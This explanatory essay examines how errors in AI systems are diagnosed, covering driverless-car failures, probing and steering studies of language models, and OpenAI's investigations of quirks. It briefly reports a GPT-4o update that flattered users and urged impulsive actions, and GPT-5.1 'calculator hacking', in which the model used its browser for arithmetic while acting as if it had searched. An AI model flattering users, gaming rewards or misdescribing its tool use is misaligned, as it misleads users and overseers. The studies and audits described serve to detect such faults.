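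Distance and poor visibility may have caused more difficulty than the bicycle. Herzberg was near the limit of the lidar's range when it first detected her, and she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. Her position in the road may also have mattered. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But the crosswalk rule it describes applied only after classification, so the rule can't explain a wrong label, though it can explain a wrong predicted path. A learned classifier could still have relied on location if its training data contained few people in the middle of a road, much as other classifiers rely on the scenery around a cow.

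Counterfactual tests could separate these possibilities. Uber could have sent a person across the same road at night without a bicycle, then with one, and repeated both tests at a crosswalk. Instead, it kept the scene the same and changed the software, running the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 version. That version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

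That result, which Uber reported to the NTSB, shows that the sensor data contained enough information to identify her. It doesn't show whether the old classifier had encoded that information or which repair mattered. Among other changes, the new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking. To separate the effects of these changes, Uber would have had to make them one at a time and rerun the software on the same data after each one.

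### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

One crash cannot show how often a fault occurs or whether a repair works. A longer record exists for one type of error made by cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In the autumn of 2025, they repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Drivers must stop for these signals because children may be crossing.

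The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, according to an email from Topka (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

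Waymo gave its diagnosis in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features meant to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

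If this account is right, the errors came from how two parts of the software worked together, not from a missing concept of a school bus. The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, and the feature that moved them on applied to it because it was a bus. The filing doesn't specify which parts Waymo had trained and which its engineers had written, but the explanation holds either way.

Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. The update also changed other aspects of how the cars behaved around school buses.

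The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another incident, in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus, and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These preliminary findings suggest a different cause from the one in the recall filing, because the car stayed stopped until the worker gave it wrong information.

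In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

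### What errors after a fix can show

Waymo may have diagnosed the problem correctly despite the later incidents. The repair may have been incomplete, or a later release may have introduced a new fault. The same violation can also have several causes, as the January incident suggests.

The mere fact that incidents recurred may be only weak evidence that Waymo misdiagnosed the cause. Suppose the probability of at least one more incident was 0.95 if Waymo had the wrong cause, and 0.7 if it had correctly found and repaired one cause among several. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so a recurrence would raise the probability of a wrong diagnosis from 50% to only 58%. Recurrence is much stronger evidence that the fix did not solve the whole problem, because further incidents would be very unlikely if it had.

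Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, it may still have reduced their rate. Waymo had deployed the faulty release widely for only about two months before it finished the update, while NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six months of school, 60% would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved. A useful comparison requires the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period, which neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published.

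Selection also affects the number of recorded violations. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms to record passing vehicles, and districts with such cameras will document more violations than districts without them, even if the cars behave the same way in both. Waymo's statement about citations has a similar weakness, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools close for the summer. The lack of citations since March may reflect better software, but it does not show that no incidents occurred.

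A lack of new errors can be just as hard to interpret. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees on board. Even a perfect record there would have been weak evidence that the new software could handle someone crossing a 45 mph road at night.

The causes of the later Waymo incidents would be more informative than their number. If the logs show that cars drove on because the software again concluded they were blocking a bus, the original diagnosis gains support and the repair was inadequate. If the logs mostly show wrong answers from remote workers or failures to detect the flashing lights, the original diagnosis could still be correct for the autumn incidents but would not explain the later ones. Waymo could test the original diagnosis directly by replaying the autumn recordings through the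 August software with only the priority-vehicle feature disabled. If the simulated cars then stayed stopped, that feature was necessary for those errors.

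## Wrong answers from language models that encode the right one

The log from the Uber car recorded the labels its software chose but not the activations behind them. When a developer publishes a language model's weights, researchers can run the model and read or change its activations. They have used this access to study ordinary mistakes, and have often found that when a model gives a wrong answer, its activations carry information about the right one.

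In 2024, users noticed that chatbots often said 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce investigated a version of this error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using Monitor, an interface for inspecting a model's neurons. *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* (Steinhardt, 2024) presents Monitor as a way to explain puzzling behaviour. While Llama compared 9.8 with 9.11, its active neurons included groups labelled as responding to dates, such as September 11, and to Bible verses. When Transluce switched these groups off, the model compared such numbers correctly more often.

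These labels suggest that the model treated the numbers as dates or Bible verses. Its answer would be right for either, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Switching the neurons off improved the model's answers, which is good evidence that they contributed to the error. But this explanation also depends on the labels, which a language model wrote. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such labels match a human expert's in quality on automated measures, but a neuron labelled "Bible verses" may still respond to other pairs of numbers with punctuation between them.

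A model would make the same error if it followed a simpler rule and treated the digits after the point as whole numbers, so that 11 counts as larger than 8. Numbers that cannot be dates or verses can help distinguish the two explanations. For example, no book of the Bible has 200 chapters, so a model that fails just as often when comparing 200.11 with 200.8 is probably not failing because of verses.

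A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's launch announcement, describes a similar repair. Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then correctly answered two. This is one success on one question, and someone who tries many groups of neurons will sometimes succeed by luck. If switching off an unrelated group had a one in ten chance of correcting the answer, someone who tried ten groups would get the correct answer at least once about 65% of the time. Switching off random groups of the same size would show how high that chance is.

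Leading models no longer make the 9.11 error, but it remains a useful example because the intervention supports part of the explanation and leaves the most memorable part uncertain.

### Familiar names and invented facts

Language models also invent facts, such as a birthplace for someone they have no information about. A model can do this even when it internally distinguishes names it can recall facts about from names it cannot. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

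They then tested whether the model used these directions by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. Steering could make the model refuse questions about things it had facts on, or invent details about unknown things when it would otherwise have refused. The directions interfered with later parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the text, where the model begins its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in a base model, but the same directions also controlled refusals in the version later trained to chat. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

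In 2025, Anthropic traced which internal features of its Claude models led to particular answers, and proposed a related explanation. A "cannot answer" signal is on by default, in this account, and features for familiar names suppress it. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the signal but the model lacks the relevant fact, the model invents an answer. The researchers tested this by changing the features directly, and could make the model decline a question it normally answered or invent an answer to one it normally declined.

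These interventions show that a recognition signal can cause or prevent an invented answer, but they do not show how often it causes the answers that models invent in ordinary use. To find out, researchers could collect facts that a model invented without steering, check whether the recognition signal was unusually strong, and test whether weakening it made the model decline to answer. If the account is right, the correct answer often cannot be recovered in these cases because the model never stored it.

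### Probes for truthfulness

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for cases where a model gives a wrong answer but encodes the right one. They trained linear probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict whether an answer the model had just written was correct. Earlier studies had usually read the activations at the last token of the question or of the response. This study read them at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, this raised the probe's AUC from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85. The best score they computed from the model's output probabilities had an AUC of 0.75. For Llama 3, the probe's advantage over output probabilities was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79.

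The probes transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities, which need no probe. The scoring was also generous, because if a probe ranked wrong answers above right ones on a new task, the researchers counted the reversed ranking as a success. Probes did transfer to some extent between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Overall, the results count against the idea that the probes had found one general signal for truth. An auditor would have to validate a probe on the kind of error they wanted to detect.

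A probe that detects a wrong answer may still be unable to identify the right one. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once, and the probe selected "Blaenavon". The table gives the model's accuracy on trivia questions for three ways of choosing an answer.

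| Pattern in the 30 samples | Usual answer | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right answer at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally common | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right answer at least once | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right answer never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

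The second row is the best evidence that a model can repeat a mistake while encoding information that would correct it. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of those cases, versus 15% for a random choice among the samples. But these questions were selected, and the gain across all questions was 8 percentage points. For the base version of Mistral, which had no instruction training, accuracy on all trivia questions fell from 63% to 62%.

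*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) similarly sorts errors by whether any of five extra samples is correct. It warns that this sorting shows which answers sampling can reach, not whether the model knows the fact. A model might guess the right town once in 30 attempts.

### Right answers that the model never gives

In the last row of the table, the probe had no right answer to choose. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, dealt with this by adding the right answer to the list themselves. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to some method of scoring candidate answers:

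K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K is much like an AUC for a single question. They say a model has *hidden knowledge* if scores computed from its activations give a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate answers included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. When the researchers scored answers by how likely Gemma was to write them, "BMW" came first, and the right answer scored higher in only three of the eight pairs. When they asked Gemma whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, five pairs were ranked correctly. A probe on Gemma's activations ranked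 all eight correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Luck could explain some of these cases, since a random ranking of the right answer and nine wrong ones puts the right answer first one time in ten. Most questions probably had more candidates, which would make a lucky ranking less likely.

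Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy was 32.0% when the right answer was added to the list, but a real user would not have that answer to add.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the model, because the probe was trained on labelled right and wrong answers to other questions and the output scores were not. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) made a more even comparison on a different task, which required linking pieces of information in the prompt. They trained one decoder on the model's final activations and another on its output scores for the candidate answers. On errors the model made late in its training, they detected no advantage for the activations. The output scores can therefore contain information about the right answer even when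 the top-scoring answer is wrong.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also argue that decoding the right answer only in cases where the model is wrong cannot show that the output discarded it. With two options, for example, the right answer in these cases is always the one the model did not choose. A decoder that learned to reverse the model's choice would therefore be perfect on errors while using only information already in the output. A fair test has to include the model's correct answers too.

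Arithmetic raises a further difficulty, because a probe might calculate the answer itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained to predict the true result were over 90% accurate, about as accurate as probes trained to predict the model's own answer. The paper leaves open whether the probes found a stored result or learned to calculate it from the numbers in the question. A probe can't easily work out the manufacturer of a bus this way, provided that its training questions don't reveal it.

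### When steering does not repair the error

In a study of medical cases, changing a model's activations mostly failed to bring out right answers that the model encoded. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short cases, of which 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

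That figure overstates the gap, because a system can have a nearly perfect AUC and still miss half the hazards if its threshold for flagging them is too high. The scoring also missed some correct responses, because the program searched for certain keywords and could overlook advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved program counted 105 hazards (72.9%) as flagged by Qwen. If those include the original 65, about half of the 79 supposed misses were scoring errors.

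The probe may also have had a shortcut. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The doctor-written cases included 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that recognized only the source of a case would score an AUC of 0.83, much as a pneumonia classifier could score 0.861 by recognizing the hospital. Probes scored at least 0.95 at every layer, including the early ones, which could also reflect a difference in writing style. Testing the probe only on the doctor-written cases would remove this shortcut.

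Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards in Qwen and in Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through named concepts. They counted the misses each change fixed and the correct detections it lost.

| Change to the model | Misses fixed | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
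| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering towards detected hazards, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering in a random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Steerling did best with the hazard concepts turned off, which makes little sense if the model relies on them to spot hazards. Changing random concepts worked about as well. In Qwen, raising hazard features had no effect on any case, and neither did raising random ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but an edit too weak to affect anything would give the same result.

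Steering towards detected hazards did better. This method used the difference between Qwen's average activations on hazards it caught and on those it missed. At strength 5, it had a net gain of 10 cases, while steering in a random direction had a net loss of 6, so Qwen probably uses some of the information in the detected-hazard direction. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not test the random direction at strength 10.

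Other attempts to steer models towards correct answers had no useful effect. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models along the direction that separated their right and wrong trivia answers. None of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength corrected any errors. Their probes also did worse than the model's confidence in its output. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the AUCs were 0.671 and 0.752 respectively. The probe result differs from that of Orgad and colleagues, perhaps because Roy and colleagues probed the first few positions of the response instead of locating the answer in it. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a similar failure to steer six models that write code by gradually refining a whole draft. Probes could detect information about correctness, but steering gave no reliable improvement.

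A general direction for correctness does not specify an answer, so adding it to the activations cannot make a model write "Blaenavon" instead of "Caerleon" unless the model has some way of turning "more correct" into a particular town. Failures to correct answers this way are therefore weak evidence against the right answer being encoded. They are better evidence that a direction that detects errors cannot necessarily be used to correct them.

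In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that a model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got wrong in some long chains of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points higher than always guessing the more common label would achieve. Steering hardly changed the model's accuracy in any of 29 set-ups. To check that the steering code worked, Liu tested it on refusals, where it did change the model's behavior.

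The direction for these errors overlapped heavily with the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in general. Steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation the model needs to answer at all, so changing one damages the other.

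Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points on held-out questions, without access to the model's activations. This suggests that the model could produce the right answer and that the steering method was the problem. Liu's probe was still modestly useful for deciding when the model should abstain, with an AUC of 0.610 on new questions.

Steering towards a particular answer has worked better. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, steering towards the answer a probe predicted repaired some errors, and the benefit grew during training. Steering towards the true answer repaired many errors even early in training, when steering towards the probe's prediction had almost no benefit. But the researchers supplied the true answer, so these repairs show that the model responds to steering, not that it had already encoded the answer.

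### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Language models can also give a correct definition and then misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme. The paper calls this pattern potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

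They argue that an exam usually works, even though it covers only a tiny part of what a student could be asked about a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S that rules out every human misunderstanding:

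if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

This guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. A language model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person does could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Tests made for people are therefore guaranteed to work on models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

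To see how often this assumption fails, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for classification was 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so the models gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time.

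These results are good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could apply the concept. They are weaker evidence that the models misunderstand concepts in a way no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people who can define the concepts fail the same tasks. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, may be hard for people too.

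People can also define a concept correctly before they can use it. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this in the case of a student who recites the quadratic formula, so they added classification questions to the keystone. This improved the results only modestly, but they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass that test only 35% of the time.

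These failures may not concern the concept at all. In the rhyming example, GPT-4o defined the scheme and recognized that its own words broke it. A faulty concept of rhyme and a failure to produce a rhyme explain this equally well. Similarly, a child who calls a cow "dog" may still be able to pick out the cow. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute such contradictions to incoherent representations of the concept, but they inferred this from the models' answers. They did not examine activations, which could show whether the two tasks draw on the same information.

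The test for contradictions had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate query. On a scale where 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. The rate of contradiction varied greatly between models even in early 2025, and these figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

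In a broader automatic test, models that had answered a question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded their answers. Mancoridis and colleagues count any disagreement between answer and grade as a failure to understand the concept, and call the resulting failure rate of 0.62 a lower bound. One of their examples shows why this method may overcount failures. A model wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. The answer was correct, but the model graded it as wrong. It may have misunderstood what a third cousin is, or miscounted the generations once.

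## ChatGPT's growing use of the word goblin

A developer can examine a model's training, as well as its activations, to find the origin of a mistake. OpenAI looked at training when it investigated why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, a mostly harmless mistake that appeared in real use.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check for those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

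The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them mostly in conversations where users had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Choosing it added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the rates per response compare as follows:

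(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word "goblin" about 78 times as often as other responses. The ratio would have been 1 if Nerdy had produced 66.7% of all responses, matching its share of the goblin mentions.

This shows that the habit was concentrated in Nerdy responses. It also counts against OpenAI's alternative explanation, a general internet trend, which should have spread the word more evenly. It doesn't show why Nerdy responses mentioned goblins more often. An instruction to be playful might make any model mention them more, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. It also doesn't show what the model represents when it writes the word.

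### The reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI next looked at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the kinds of response that score highly become more likely. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with these words higher. If the words had not affected the scores, the figure should have been around half.

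Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that Nerdy users simply ask different questions. But a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and those may have earned the reward. OpenAI could test whether the word itself mattered by replacing only "goblin" in a response and scoring it again. Either way, training would have made goblins more common, as long as they tended to appear with the style that earned the reward.

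The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The equal proportions also suggest that this training did not create the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses. If one rate is 78 times another and both double, the ratio is still 78. The playful prompt or some earlier training probably caused much of the difference between Nerdy and other responses, while the reward explains why goblins became more common everywhere.

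Training on model-written text may have strengthened the habit. Developers often use a model's responses as examples for later training, so the next model can learn to imitate a word that the previous one overused. OpenAI found many responses with goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 overused references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most of its references to frogs were legitimate.

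OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and the words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit. Like Google's block on the "gorilla" label, that instruction did not fix the model itself. A model trained after the changes to the reward and data would test the diagnosis better, but OpenAI's post includes no results from one.

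### What the model may have learned

OpenAI's post traces the habit to training but reports no probe or other test of the model's internals. The model may have learned to use a few particular words more often, or a broader category, something like "odd creature that makes an explanation funnier". The model's mentions of raccoons and pigeons suggest a category, but the reward could have favoured each word separately. Rewarding a model only for mentioning goblins, then counting how often it mentions pigeons, would help to distinguish these explanations.

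Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied a similar habit in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained copies of each model on answers that always included "goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy, and then tested each copy under all the prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to the other prompts. With some other training prompts, it appeared mostly under the training prompt itself.

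Before training, the researchers could partly predict how far a habit would spread to other prompts. For each system prompt, they averaged the model's activations over 10,000 ordinary texts and measured the distance from the average with no system prompt added. After training, they measured how narrow each habit was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Habits trained under more distant prompts tended to be narrower, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across goblins and three other behaviours.

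The researchers then replaced a trained copy's activations at one layer with those of the original model. In copies with a narrow habit, doing this at the system prompt made goblins much rarer. In the helpful-assistant copy, the replacement reduced goblins when made at the marker that opens the model's reply, which is the same under every prompt. This is causal evidence that wide and narrow versions of the habit depend on activations at different places in the text, but it doesn't show whether the models had learned a word or a category.

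The results are also an imperfect guide to ChatGPT, because these small models learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward. One experiment used a "playful" prompt, roughly comparable to Nerdy, and the habit stayed fairly specific to it, with goblins 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to respond to the playful prompt as it would without one, and then taught it about goblins, the gap only fell to 51 points. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, a playful reward alone may not explain why the habit spread, and the recycled responses would have played a larger role.

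### Flattery that passed the tests

About half a year before the goblin investigation began, OpenAI withdrew a model update because of a more serious habit. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how a GPT-4o update released on April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic (too eager to please). It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

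OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

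The users' approval was poor evidence against flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose the chance of a good result was 90% if the update flattered users more and 60% if it did not. Someone who had put the chance of a flattery problem at 20% should then have raised it to 27% after seeing the good result. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes experiments with 2,405 people that support this reasoning. Participants preferred assistants that validated them, even though the advice made them less willing to repair their conflicts with others.

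OpenAI again looked for the cause in training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The evidence is weaker than in the goblin case, because restoring the old version showed that something in the update was responsible but not which change. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each left out one change.

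### Calculator hacking and tests built from real conversations

In December 2025, OpenAI reported a third habit, found in evaluations built on conversations with real users. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking" and classified it as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the designers intended.

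*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method more fully. The researchers take recent conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models count instances of known kinds. The result is a forecast of how often each kind will occur after release.

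The researchers found that such an audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They ran this test afterwards, on a fairly common behaviour, and describe it as limited evidence that the audit can find new problems. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Their least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate.

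Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how its tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked, so better engineering could reduce them. Typical forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories that a developer most needs to know about, those where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

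### Grouping errors in bulk

Once a researcher noticed the word "goblin", OpenAI knew to count it. To find patterns that nobody has noticed, auditors can sample a model's errors, label each one, group similar ones, describe what each group has in common, and test the description. Developers also search stored transcripts for a known type of error, as Anthropic did for Claude's attacks on real systems during security tests.

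*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early automatic method for images. It groups pictures that are close together in the representations of a model such as CLIP and on which the classifier makes similar errors, then describes each group with a phrase close to it in those representations. The researchers tested it on 1,235 problems with a known group on which the model did badly because the group was rare, had many wrong labels or broke a misleading correlation. Domino found 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of settings.

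A group of similar mistakes can be misleading. Suppose 15 of the 20 stop signs a model missed were in snow. If three quarters of all stop signs were in snow, the model may be no worse in snow than elsewhere. For the same reason, OpenAI needed to know what share of all responses came from Nerdy.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people make this kind of mistake. They showed 15 people a total of 40 groups of pictures from Domino and a rival method, plus random selections of errors, and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected other pictures that fitted each description and checked whether the detector did worse on them. People were right more often with the two methods than with the random selections. But descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a group were no more likely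 to be right, and different people often described the same group differently.

Language models now do much of this work. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used one to classify about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. It compared each answer with a reference answer or other models' correct answers, where these existed, and gave the first major error a short label. It then merged the labels into 17 categories, which covered 95.2% of the errors. On three benchmarks meant to test knowledge or reasoning, about 44% of the errors were mainly of other kinds, such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing parts of an answer. A low score on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems.

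A second language model checked the categories by choosing between the assigned label and another one picked at random. It chose the assigned label 92% of the time. This is an easy test because a random alternative is often obviously wrong. Choosing between "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning" would be harder. The labels also describe errors in the text of the answer, and each error may have several causes inside the model.

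*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses vague descriptions of failures by using near misses, which are questions that closely resemble the failed ones but that the model answered correctly. The program writes questions on unexplored topics and variations on earlier questions, then checks the answers with web searches and code. It groups the failures by both the question and the type of error. A language model then describes each group based on typical failures and on pairs of a failure and its near miss. For example, if a model failed to convert 3.7 miles to kilometres but succeeded with 4 miles, "fails at unit conversion" would be too broad.

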